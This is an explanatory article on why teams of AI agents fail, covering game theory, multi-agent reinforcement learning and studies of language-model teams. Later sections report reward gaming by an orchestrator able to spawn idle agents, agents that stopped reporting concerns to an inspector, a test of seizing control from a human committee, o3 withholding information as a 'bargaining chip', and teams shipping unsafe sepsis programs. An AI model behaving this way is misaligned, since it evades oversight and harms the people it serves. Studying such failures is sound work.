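Fixed roles may be unfair if one role is better than the other. Suppose two robots meet at a narrow door. If one goes first, it gets 5 and the one that waits gets 3. If both go or both wait, they get nothing. With no way to tell who should go first, each robot might choose at random. In the equilibrium where both do this, each goes with probability 5/8 and earns less than 2 on average.

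They can do much better with a random signal that both can see. Suppose they agree that robot A goes first if a coin lands heads and robot B goes first if it lands tails. If the other robot follows the coin, the robot that should wait gets 3 by waiting and nothing by going, and the robot that should go gets 5 by going and nothing by waiting. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, and each earns 4 on average. Robert Aumann introduced this idea in 1974 and called it *correlated equilibrium*. Agents receive linked signals, and each does best to follow its own signal if the others follow theirs. A traffic light works the same way. Taking turns, which GPT-4 failed to learn, gives the same average without a coin, but the players have to agree who goes first.

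## How does each problem appear when agents learn by reinforcement?

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns its policy, or decision rule, by trial and error instead of receiving it from a designer. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. In *multi-agent reinforcement learning* (MARL), several agents learn at once in the same environment.

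In the simplest version, *independent learning*, each agent treats the others as part of its environment. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Coordination across Diverse Applications*, identify its main weakness as *non-stationarity*, meaning that the environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning too. If one of the matching robots usually goes left and the other usually goes right, each finds that the other site would have earned a higher reward. If both switch, they miss each other again, although each has responded correctly to what its partner used to do. The standard proofs that a single learner will eventually find the best policy assume that the environment's rules stay fixed, so they do not cover this case.

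### Cognition: who earned the reward?

Learning agents lack information in two ways. Each agent sees only part of the world when it acts, as in the Dec-POMDP. While learning, it also sees only the team's total reward, and working out which agents earned that reward is the *credit assignment* problem.

If ten robots each succeed or fail at a separate job with equal probability, and the team reward is one point per success, one robot's success adds 1 to the total, but the luck of the other nine typically moves it up or down by 1.5. In a team of 100, the others' luck typically moves the total by about 5. A robot in the larger team therefore needs about 11 times as many trials to measure the effect of its own work as precisely.

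A common remedy is *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, usually in a simulator, a central program uses every agent's observations and actions to evaluate what each agent did. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own observations. For the hidden-site robots, giving the training program the survivors' location could speed up learning which policies work. The robots would still lack this information on a real mission, so their best policy with the 80 per cent sensor still earns 8.

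Some of these methods split the team's expected reward into a part for each agent. Sunehag and colleagues (2018) introduced *value decomposition networks* (VDN), which use a simple sum:

Q_total = Q₁(o₁, a₁) + Q₂(o₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(oₙ, aₙ)

Here Qᵢ is a score for agent i's action aᵢ, given its observations oᵢ. Training adjusts the scores until their sum predicts the team's reward. Each agent can then pick its highest-scoring action, and these separate choices together give the highest sum.

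A sum can be accurate only if the value of one agent's action does not depend on what the others do. In the matching task, going left is worth 10 or 0 depending on what the partner does. If the robots try all four combinations equally often, the closest sum predicts 5 for every combination, so they cannot use it to choose between them.

Rashid and colleagues (2018) relaxed this restriction in QMIX, which combines the scores with a neural network. The network can combine them differently in different states of the world, but it must satisfy

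∂Q_total/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i.

QMIX requires that raising one agent's score never lower the team's, so the team score is still highest when each agent picks its own highest-scoring action. QMIX can represent a rescue worth 10 if both robots go and nothing otherwise, which a sum of the robots' separate scores cannot. But each agent must rank its actions in the same order whatever the others do at that moment. The matching task breaks this condition because left is better when the partner goes left and worse when the partner goes right.

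An inaccurate prediction does not always lead to a bad choice. QMIX could assign a value of 10 to "both left" and 3.33 to each of the other three combinations. The value for "both right" would be wrong, but robots that chose the combination with the highest value would always meet.

Another approach estimates what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018) did this in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, known as COMA. A central program learns to estimate the value Q of every combination of actions in each state s. Agent i's credit for an action is then

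Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | oᵢ) Q(s, a₋ᵢ, a′ᵢ)

where a is the combination that the team chose, a₋ᵢ is the other agents' part of it, and πᵢ gives the probability of each action a′ᵢ that agent i could have taken. The second term, the *counterfactual baseline*, is the average value over those actions while the others' actions stay the same.

For example, suppose two robots receive a reward of 8 in a mission where robot A searches, and would have received 10 if A had rested. If A searches half the time, its baseline is ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so its credit for searching is 8 − 9 = −1. The reward of 8 alone might have made searching look like a good decision.

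The baseline tests changes by only one agent at a time. COMA therefore finds nothing to improve in a person-by-person optimal plan, even if the agents would do better by changing together. The central program must also estimate the value of combinations that the agents have rarely tried.

Simpler methods have since matched these specialised methods on some tests. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which agents that shared one policy and trained only on the team reward did as well in the computer game StarCraft. Ignoring credit assignment makes each trial less informative, but enough trials can make up for that.

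### Cooperation: why independent learners defect

The methods above assume that all agents have the same reward. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) expected much research to focus on such cases, and argued for more work on agents whose interests partly conflict, where trust, deception and commitment matter.

Leibo and colleagues (2017) studied conflicts of this kind in *sequential social dilemmas*. In these games, agents cooperate or defect through policies carried out over many small actions, and the payoffs from those policies form a social dilemma. In Gathering, two agents collect apples that grow back, and each can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from the game. Firing takes time and earns nothing directly, but it leaves more apples for the agent that fired. Independent learners mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful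 and became aggressive when apples were scarce.

The robots with the shirking option show why learning leads this way. If robot A goes with probability a and robot B with probability b, the payoff table gives average payoffs of

V_A = 1 − a + 5b and V_B = 1 − b + 5a.

Many algorithms adjust a policy in whichever direction raises the agent's own payoff. V_A falls by 1 for each unit increase in a, whatever b is. Robot A therefore learns to go less often, and so does B, until both always shirk, even though each loses 5 for each unit decrease in its partner's probability of going.

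*Reward sharing* changes the payoffs that the agents learn from. If each robot's training reward gives weight 1 − w to its own payoff and w to its partner's, the effect of a on A's reward becomes

−(1 − w) + 5w = 6w − 1.

A robot now gains by going more often if w is above 1/6. A weight of ½ gives each robot half the joint payoff, which also solved the shirking problem earlier. In a large group, however, sharing rewards makes credit assignment harder, because each agent's reward depends on everyone else's luck. It also requires someone to control all the agents' training, and rival companies would not usually give one another that control.

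*Opponent shaping* leaves the payoffs alone and changes how an agent learns. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA), Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2018) had each agent take account of its partner's next learning step. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two policies. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner adjusts it to raise

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂

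and η is the size of the partner's learning steps.

In a single mission, this would not help the robots. B gains by shirking more often whatever A does, so A cannot influence what B learns. When missions repeat, A can reward B for going. Let A go with probability r after each mission in which B went, and shirk after each mission in which B shirked. On average, A then goes in a fraction rb of missions, and the payoffs become

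V_A = 1 + (5 − r)b and V_B = 1 + (5r − 1)b.

B now gains by going more often if r is above 1/5. With r and b both at 0.5, A gets 3.25. If A raises r to 0.6 and b stays the same, A's payoff falls to 3.20, so an ordinary learner would lower r. A LOLA learner also accounts for B's next learning step. If that step changes b by 0.1 × (5r − 1), b rises to 0.65 when r is 0.5 and to 0.70 when r is 0.6. A then gets 3.93 with r at 0.5 and 4.08 with r at 0.6, so the LOLA learner raises r.

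In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LOLA learners often learned tit for tat, in which each agent cooperates at first and then copies its partner's last move. Pairs of independent learners mostly defected.

An agent can shape its partner's learning and still treat it unfairly. If A holds r at 0.25, B still learns to go every time. A then averages 5.75 and B 1.25, and their joint payoff is 7 instead of the possible 10. LOLA also needs to know or estimate the partner's payoffs and learning rule. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu and colleagues (2022) removed the need for the learning rule by having the agent learn from experience how its partner's policy changes over many rounds. Their agents could also exploit simpler learners.

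### Coordination: the climbing game

Learners with identical rewards and full knowledge of each other's actions can still miss the best outcome. Claus and Boutilier (1998) showed this with the *climbing game* in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. Two agents each choose one of three actions, and both receive the reward listed in the table for that pair of actions.

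| | Column agent chooses 1 | Column agent chooses 2 | Column agent chooses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row agent chooses 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row agent chooses 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row agent chooses 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best result, 11, requires both agents to choose action 1. But at the start of training, each agent tries actions more or less at random. Against a random partner, actions 1, 2 and 3 average −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7 for the row agent, and −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7 for the column agent. Both agents therefore drift towards action 3, which has the highest average, and earn 5.

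From there, they improve one agent at a time. While the column agent keeps choosing action 3, the row agent can raise the reward from 5 to 6 by switching to action 2. The column agent can then raise it to 7 by also switching to action 2. They stop there because if either agent alone switched to action 1, the reward would fall to −30.

Both "1 and 1" and "2 and 2" are Nash equilibria, and the agents could move from the second to the first, which is better, just by agreeing to play action 1. Without an agreement, an agent whose partner is choosing between actions 1 and 2 should choose action 1 only if it is at least 73 per cent sure that the partner will too. Otherwise, action 3 or action 2 gives a higher average reward.

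COMA would not help much here, because when both agents usually choose action 2, its baseline correctly shows that one agent switching alone to action 1 leads to a much lower reward. QMIX cannot represent the table, because the row agent's ranking of actions 1 and 2 depends on the column agent's choice.

One remedy is to make the agents optimistic. Lauer and Riedmiller (2000) proposed that each agent remember only the best reward each action has produced. The row agent would then value its actions at 11, 7 and 5 and choose the first, and the column agent would also choose its first action. This works if the same pair of actions always brings the same reward. If rewards are random, the agents can overvalue an action that got a lucky reward. For example, if "3 and 3" gave a reward of 50 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, it would still average 5, but both agents would value action 3 at 50.

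Another remedy is to train the pair as if it were one agent with nine possible actions, one for each combination of the two agents' choices. This learner would soon find the payoff of 11 because it never has to guess what a partner will do. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the team, and ten agents with three actions each have 59,049.

### Partners who never trained together

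Agents that train together can settle on a convention that a new partner will not know. The usual training method, *self-play*, pairs an agent with copies of itself, so it rewards any convention the copies happen to share. *Zero-shot coordination* is the problem of producing agents that work well with partners they have not trained with.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) illustrate the coordination problem in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull one lever, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two copies of an agent trained by self-play will settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time, but another pair may settle on a different lever. If each pair settles on one of the nine at random, agents from different pairs will match only one time in nine, for an average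 score of 0.11.

*Other-play* prevents agents from relying on arbitrary labels. It uses the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling its parts that leave the game itself unchanged. Here, the nine levers that pay 1 can swap labels freely. Self-play looks for policies that maximise the expected score J(π₁, π₂). Other-play instead maximises the average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over all the symmetries φ, where φ(π₂) is the partner's policy with the labels changed. During training, an agent that always pulls the third lever therefore often meets a partner whose "third lever" is a different one. It averages only 0.11. The lever that pays 0.9 has no twin, so an agent that pulls it always matches and averages 0.9. Agents trained separately by this method will all find that lever.

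This is the same reasoning that led the team reasoners to choose the one school over the two hospitals, but here it is built into the training method. Hu and colleagues also tested other-play on Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. A self-play pair might learn that a hint about red cards means "discard your oldest card". Other-play relabels the colours during training, so a code like this stops working. When paired with independently trained partners, and with human players in a small test, the resulting agents scored better than self-play agents.

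Other-play cannot break a perfect tie. The matching robots' two sites differ only in their labels, so other-play can do no better than chance in a single mission. It also doesn't resolve the choice between options that differ but are equally good. If the robots could meet at one school or one hospital, separate training runs could settle on different buildings. The designer must also know the game's symmetries, which are hard to list for anything as complicated as a real workplace.

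### Training teams of language models

Language models do not have to invent a code, because they already share a language, but developers have still had trouble training them to work in teams. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) report in *Organizing Intelligence* that OpenAI researchers observed that agents trained together readily end up working separately.

According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributes the difficulty partly to earlier training. Developers had trained earlier reasoning models to think alone. Messages from other agents disrupted the models' work, and the models seemed to prefer working solo. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, with tools for sending messages.

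The collapse may also be a coordination problem like the climbing game. Suppose writing a useful message lowers the team's reward by 1, reading messages lowers it by 1, and a message that one agent writes and another reads raises it by 6. Two agents that use messages then gain 4 overall. But writing to a partner that never reads, or reading when the partner never writes, only lowers the reward by 1. Working separately is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and learners that start there gain nothing by changing one at a time. The reports do not show which explanation matters more.

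Developers have responded by rewarding teamwork directly. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5, in which one agent, the orchestrator, can create up to 100 others and give them work. The orchestrator's reward was

r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish.

The first part of the reward depends on the quality of the result, the second on using agents in parallel, and the third on whether those agents finish their assigned work. The orchestrator could easily exploit a bonus for parallel work alone by creating agents with nothing useful to do. Moonshot gradually reduced the weights λ₁ and λ₂ during training. It initially trained only the orchestrator and kept the other agents fixed to avoid the credit assignment problem.

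### One reward for a whole organisation

Zarov and colleagues took the opposite approach with Avalon-M1-Mini, a model with 120 billion parameters that the company General Reasoning trained in 2026. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, which are copies with different instructions. They all share files and a message board. In training, the model attempted each task 16 times, usually as an organisation, and the algorithm compared each attempt's total reward with the others'. It then gave the same credit, positive or negative, to every word the agents wrote in that attempt.

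An idle specialist in a successful organisation got as much credit as the one that solved the task. Training this way can work because, over many attempts, useful actions occur more often in the successful ones. But it requires a lot of data, and the training batches grew from 200 to 900 groups of attempts. Zarov and colleagues doubt that this method alone would be enough for teams of hundreds.

They also gave the agents some incentive to work together. An attempt lost reward if it used fewer specialists than the budget allowed. Each attempt also had a time limit, so agents that divided the work could earn more reward before time ran out. The limit rose from two hours to just over five during training.

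Over 200 training steps, the average score across single agents and organisations of different sizes rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent on 16 benchmarks that were not part of training. The fully trained model did better with eight specialists than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and its average across all 16 was 3.6 points higher. Two other models did worse on 12 of the 16 in the same arrangement, possibly because they were unfamiliar with its tools.

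Two further comparisons show where the gain came from. In one, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as much as the organisation. In the other, eight agents worked without communicating, and another copy picked the best answer. These are some of the scores:

| Type of task | One agent | Organisation with eight specialists | One agent, same amount of text | Eight separate agents |
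|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Professional work** | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| **Mathematical proofs** | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| **Searching for facts** | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| **Command-line tasks** | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

On the benchmarks where the organisation beat the single agent, extra thinking by one agent recovered about four fifths of the gain. Teamwork mattered most for professional work, which the agents could divide. Eight separate attempts did better on searches for facts, because often one succeeded and the selector could identify it.

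The organisation's clearest advantage was speed. It took about a third as long as the single agent that wrote the same amount, and a little over half as long as the eight separate agents. In Patel's interview *Noam Brown* (2026), Brown similarly describes teams as a way to get more thinking done in a given time, though somewhat less efficiently, because no single agent has all the context.

The organisations also changed how they worked. The share in which at least one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 per cent. In software projects, chief executives increasingly hired a lead engineer, who wrote most of the code while others tested it. The share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10 to nearly 60 per cent.

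### Does a shared reward teach cooperation?

A shared reward makes the agents a team in Marschak and Radner's sense, but only during training. Zarov and colleagues tested whether agents trained this way would still help each other in games where each had its own payoff. In a public goods game, agents contributed 49 per cent of their money after 50 training steps and 81 per cent after 100. Contributions then fell to 31 per cent at step 150 and ended at about 50 per cent. When agents could punish those who gave too little, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 per cent.

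In a stag hunt for eight agents, at least six had to choose the stag for the hunt to succeed, while choosing the hare guaranteed a payoff of 4. The share of agents that chose the stag fell from 98 to 56 per cent over training. Groups succeeded in nearly all three rounds at the start and in about 1.5 by the end.

Punishment solved the cooperation problem in the public goods game, whereas the stag hunters had a coordination problem. In their written reasoning, the stag hunters referred more often to hare as the safe choice, but they did not refer more often to their own interests. One agent noted that only four agents had chosen stag in the previous round and concluded that choosing it again was too risky.

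These results come from a single training run, and Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparable model to work alone, so the shared reward may not have caused the changes. During training, agents always worked with copies that shared their goal, so they had little reason to learn when to trust a partner with different interests.

A team that shares one reward can also serve people outside the team badly. In one test, agents could have taken control from a human committee, but none did at any stage of training. After 50 steps, every group had at least one agent that reported its concerns to an independent inspector, but from step 100 onwards at most 7 per cent of groups did. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, though they did not test this explanation.

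## How can one find out which problem a failing team of AI agents has?

A team's score shows how much it lost but not why. In principle, one could divide the loss among the team's problems by comparing its actual result with what it could have achieved without some of them. The version below is an illustration, not an established measure.

### Dividing a loss

Suppose the survivors are at the left site if two robots' sensor readings match and at the right site if the readings differ. Each robot sees only its own reading, which by itself reveals nothing about the site, and the robots cannot exchange messages. They travel together to one of the sites, where each can search or do nothing. A robot that searches loses 4 points for the battery power it uses. At the correct site, each robot receives 6 points for every robot that searches, and at the wrong site searching achieves nothing. For the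 trip home, each robot picks one of two meeting places, and each receives 2 points if they pick the same one.

| Situation | Joint payoff | Loss compared with the row above | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pooled readings, unlimited computation** | 20 | – | – |
| **Best rules using separate readings** | 8 | 12 | Cognition |
| **Best equilibrium given each robot's own interests** | 4 | 4 | Cooperation |
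| **Actual result** | 2 | 2 | Coordination |

With pooled readings, both robots search the correct site, which earns them 2 × (12 − 4) = 16, and they gain another 4 by meeting up. With separate readings, they reach the correct site only half the time, so searching earns them 4 on average. But if its partner searches, a robot averages 2 by searching too and 3 by doing nothing. In equilibrium neither searches, and they can earn at most the 4 for meeting up. If they pick meeting points at random, they average 2.

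The last row can also include losses from faulty reasoning, such as a robot misjudging which choice has the higher payoff. It can even show a gain. If both robots searched even though searching lowers the searcher's own payoff, as some language models cooperate when they would gain by defecting, they would average 6, more than in the best equilibrium.

Each problem's share of the loss also depends on the order in which one removes the problems. Telling the robots the correct site would alone raise their result from 2 to 18, because each robot would then do better by searching, whatever its partner did. Giving each robot half the joint payoff would alone raise the result from 2 to 6, and agreeing on a meeting point would alone raise it from 2 to 4. These gains add up to 22, which is more than the total loss of 18 because either of the first two changes would remove the cooperation problem.

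Most of these payoffs are hard to calculate for real teams. The best rules for agents with separate information may be impossible to find in a reasonable time, and the best equilibrium depends on each agent's preferences, which are often unclear for a language model. Researchers therefore usually change one part of a team and measure the effect.

Such a comparison is informative only if the change affects one thing. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, cite Ao and colleagues' argument that many comparisons fail this condition. If one team design also gives its agents more searches or longer transcripts, a higher score may come from the extra information rather than better organisation. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compared five designs on 100 forecasting questions, using the same model, tools and prompt template. No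 difference between any two designs remained statistically clear after they corrected for the number of comparisons, so a careful test may need far more questions.

### Automating half of an exchange

Yadav and colleagues made this kind of change when they automated either the requests or the answers in groups of ten agents. The groups worked for 20 rounds with 100 pieces of information. Each agent always had two open tasks, each task required four pieces, and a public directory listed who held which pieces. An agent that sent a piece kept a copy. Agents were told to maximise the group's total revenue, but each earned revenue only from the tasks it submitted.

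The best approach was simply to request every missing piece, answer every request, and submit each task as soon as it was complete. A program that did this finished 204 tasks on average, which Yadav and colleagues used as the ceiling. They ran each model five times in each condition. They also tried two remedies that left the agents in control of both requests and answers. One explained the best approach in the instructions, and the other paid a bonus for each piece shared, worth 10 per cent of a task. The table shows results for six of the eight models. The first three columns of figures are percentages of the ceiling, and the last two show the change in completed tasks compared with the unaided group.

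| Model | Unaided | Automatic requests | Automatic answers | Clearer instructions | Sharing bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **o3** | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | +82.6% | +190.7% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | +99.3% | +74.5% |
| **o3-mini** | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | +25.3% | +19.6% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% | +78.0% | +46.8% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | +5.9% | −4.7% |
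| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | +2.4% | +1.1% |

Unlike o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered requests reliably, and automating its requests removed almost all of its small loss.

The o3-mini result is harder to interpret. Automatic requests reduced these groups' output by about two thirds, although the agents no longer had to make the requests themselves. The system sent requests to every agent that held a missing piece, and messages per completed task rose from 4.4 to 23.3. The agents may have struggled with so many messages, in which case the change added a cognition problem.

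The results with automatic requests also reflect failures to submit, not just withholding. In that condition, o3 agents submitted only 43 per cent of the tasks for which they already held all four pieces, but they submitted all such tasks when answers were automatic.

The remedies match the diagnoses only roughly. The bonus helped o3 most, as one would expect if its agents lacked a reason to share, but even with it the groups reached only 49 per cent of the ceiling. GPT-5-mini showed a similar pattern to o3 in the automation tests but gained more from clearer instructions than from the bonus. A bonus may work partly as an instruction, because it draws attention to what the designer wants.

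### Is free withholding a cooperation problem?

Withholding brought these agents no extra revenue, so it does not obviously fit the strict definition of a cooperation problem. If the agents cared only about their own revenue, everyone sharing would be an equilibrium, because no agent could gain by stopping. The loss would then belong in the last row of the division above, with coordination problems and faulty reasoning.

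The team may have had a cooperation problem if some agents had an aim other than the one in their instructions. Every agent could see a board listing everyone's revenue, and an agent that wanted to earn more than its colleagues would gain by holding them back. When Yadav and colleagues hid the board, along with the agents' records of their own earlier thoughts and some public messages, GPT-5-mini's output rose by 48.8 per cent. Because they hid all of these at the same time, rivalry is only one possible explanation.

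The agents' written reasoning gives more direct evidence about o3. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 private thoughts for phrases about withholding, bargaining or putting oneself first, and found them in 39.3 per cent of o3's. One agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". This suggests o3 treated a free exchange as a negotiation. However, they found such phrases in only 0.1 per cent of o3-mini's thoughts, although o3-mini did almost as badly when requests were automatic. Similar behaviour can therefore have different causes, or the same cause may not always appear in what a model writes.

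These models date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how willingly current models share. Researchers can still use the method with newer ones.

### What labels can show

Reading transcripts takes less work than running new experiments, and several groups have tried to sort failures by doing so. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 records, or *traces*, of work by seven multi-agent systems. Six experts studied about 150 traces and listed 14 kinds of failure. Three annotators refined the definitions until they largely agreed, and OpenAI's o1 then labelled the full collection. On a test set, 94 per cent of its labels matched the experts'.

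The 14 kinds fall into three categories:

- **System design (44.2 per cent of failures).** Examples include repeating a step, ignoring part of the task and not recognising when the work is finished.
- **Misalignment between agents (32.3 per cent).** Examples include drifting away from the task, failing to ask for clarification and doing something that contradicts one's own reasoning.
- **Verification (23.5 per cent).** Agents stop too early, or check the result badly or not at all.

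These categories don't match cognition, cooperation and coordination. An agent working alone can also repeat a step, so repeating a step need not involve any of the three problems. "Misalignment between agents" could involve all of them.

In one trace, a supervisor agent tried to log in to a phone app with an email address. The agent that ran the app had instructions showing that the username should be a phone number, but reported only that the login details were wrong. The supervisor did not ask why, and the attempts kept failing. By the single-change test this is a cognition problem, because stating the username rule would have removed the obstacle and nothing suggests that the agent gained by leaving it out. Cemri and colleagues label the failure "information withholding", which sounds like a cooperation problem, but they warn that missing information can result from withholding, from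 ignoring a message or from losing track of the conversation.

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports that the failures in this collection sort "almost perfectly" into universal problems that every organisation must solve. Puranam, Alexy and Reitzig (2014), in *What's "New" About New Forms of Organizing?*, list four such problems: dividing work into tasks, allocating the tasks, distributing rewards and providing information. Distributing rewards is close to the problem of cooperation, and providing information covers parts of both cognition and coordination. Dividing and allocating work can affect all three, because a bad division may separate facts that belong together, give an agent a reason to shirk, or leave two agents doing the same job.

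A good fit of this kind supports the claim that AI teams and human organisations face similar tasks. It is weaker evidence about what causes failures, because almost any failure can be fitted into broad categories. One can know that a team provided information badly without knowing whether its members lacked time, had a reason to keep quiet, or each expected someone else to speak.

Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, re-examined traces that Cemri and colleagues had marked as misalignment between agents, and found that this one label can cover different problems. They excluded 258 of the initial 423 traces because the supposed partner was only a program that ran code and had no knowledge to misjudge. They then examined 242 traces from the other systems, including some outside the initial set. Only 39 were clear cases of one agent failing to take account of what another knew or intended. The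 true number may be higher, because they also required each case to yield a clear test question.

Another difficulty is that successful teams make mistakes too. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,211 failed debates, in which several models discussed a problem over two or more rounds and gave a wrong answer. For comparison, a model that did not know the outcome labelled 500 successful debates and found at least one error in 91.2 per cent of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35 per cent, so counting them only in failed debates would have overstated their importance.

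The largest difference was in "persistent wrong framing", which appeared in 60 per cent of failed debates and 8 per cent of successful ones. But a group that reaches the wrong answer has often held on to a wrong view of the problem, so this label partly describes the failure it is supposed to explain.

Pitre and colleagues learned more about causes by comparing designs that differed in one respect. On questions that required facts from several documents, letting agents search for evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent, which points to a cognition problem. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no clear difference. The error labels alone would have been misleading, because agreement on a wrong answer made up a larger share of errors in teams with search tools. Its share rose even though it happened less often in those teams, because other errors fell by more.

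Labels are even less reliable when agents work for different people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the same act can be loyal to one client and a failure for another. An agent that refuses to reveal the highest price its user will pay may be withholding information, but it is also doing its job. Knowing who the agents work for still suggests which problem to look for. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, associate failures from misaligned incentives with settings where agents from several organisations interact.

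Reading traces can still help one choose which change to test. Cemri and colleagues noticed that in ChatDev, a simulated software company, one agent sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive's consent. Giving the chief executive the final say increased the success rate by 9.4 per cent, and adding a check against the task's overall aim increased it by 15.6 per cent. Other researchers test individual steps, which provides evidence about causes that reading a transcript cannot. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes a tool trained on traces labelled by changing a step and rerunning the rest (counterfactual replay) and by inserting a known error (fault injection).

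### When nobody checks the whole system

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, combined experiments with labels to study why teams of Anthropic's models sometimes act less safely than one copy of the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even treating only the 27 patients needed to meet the safety goal and discharging the rest would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

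The standard team had a manager, who divided the program into eight parts, and eight programmers, who shared files but could not message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught sepsis 59 percentage points less often than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and at most about 5 for the two weaker models.

In a second task, the agents wrote a program to recommend news articles, and the popular articles were often false. The ranking of the models changed. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's record on one task was therefore a poor guide to how its teams would behave on another.

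Srinivasan and colleagues tried many changes to the team. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, whether the reviewers were specialists, fellow programmers or the manager, and whether or not they were told to look for safety problems. Making every programmer responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably help either, nor did requiring them to report concerns to the manager.

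In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements and made one programmer the *safety lead*, who was responsible for the safety of the finished system and could change any file. The table shows how many percentage points the safety score improved over the standard team's, averaged across all five models.

| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| **Group chat** | 12.5 | 4.3 |
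| **Safety document** | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| **Safety lead** | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| **Safety lead and document** | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| **One agent instead of a team** | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The effects of the group chat on the sepsis task and of the safety lead alone on the news task were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In another test, on consulting proposals, teams running the older Opus 4.1 also produced work that was less ethical than a single agent's, and adding an independent ethics lead made the teams' work more ethical than the single agent's.

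Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency to do less to prevent a harm when others could also act. A language model read the transcripts of the sepsis task and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Controlling for these three behaviours shrank the average gap between teams and single agents by 84 per cent, from 24.1 to 3.9 points. On the news task, the same analysis explained only 16 per cent of the gap.

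The 84 per cent does not measure cause, as Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge. They assigned the team designs at random, but not the testing, noticing and fixing. A bad program also gives agents more harm to notice, and among runs with the same amount of testing and fixing, those in which an agent noticed harm had lower safety scores. The model that labelled the transcripts also had each program's performance results. It had to support every positive label with a quotation, but the results could still have influenced its labelling.

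### Which problem is diffusion of responsibility?

A lower safety score does not necessarily mean a lower joint payoff, because programs that miss more patients also tend to save more money. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's balance between safety and savings as the target, so the team's joint payoff is lower only if one accepts that balance. For sepsis this is easy to accept, since the task's instructions describe a missed case as fatal.

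Diffusion of responsibility among people can be a cooperation problem, because each bystander may want somebody to help but prefer to avoid the trouble themselves. These agents shared a goal, and the experiment gave none of them a private reward for leaving the work to others. They may instead have followed their instructions too narrowly, since each programmer had been told to complete one part.

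Some of the loss looks like a cognition problem, because a programmer that never runs the complete program doesn't know that the program misses patients. But teams were also less likely than single agents to fix the harm after noticing it, so missing knowledge can't explain all of the loss.

The safety lead's success on the sepsis task suggests that the team had a coordination problem. Somebody had to check the whole program, any of the eight programmers could have done it, and appointing one of them added no information about patients and no reward. Making everybody responsible works less well because each programmer can still expect another to do the checking. The lead could edit any file, but that alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because programmers who shared responsibility were also told to fix problems wherever they found them.

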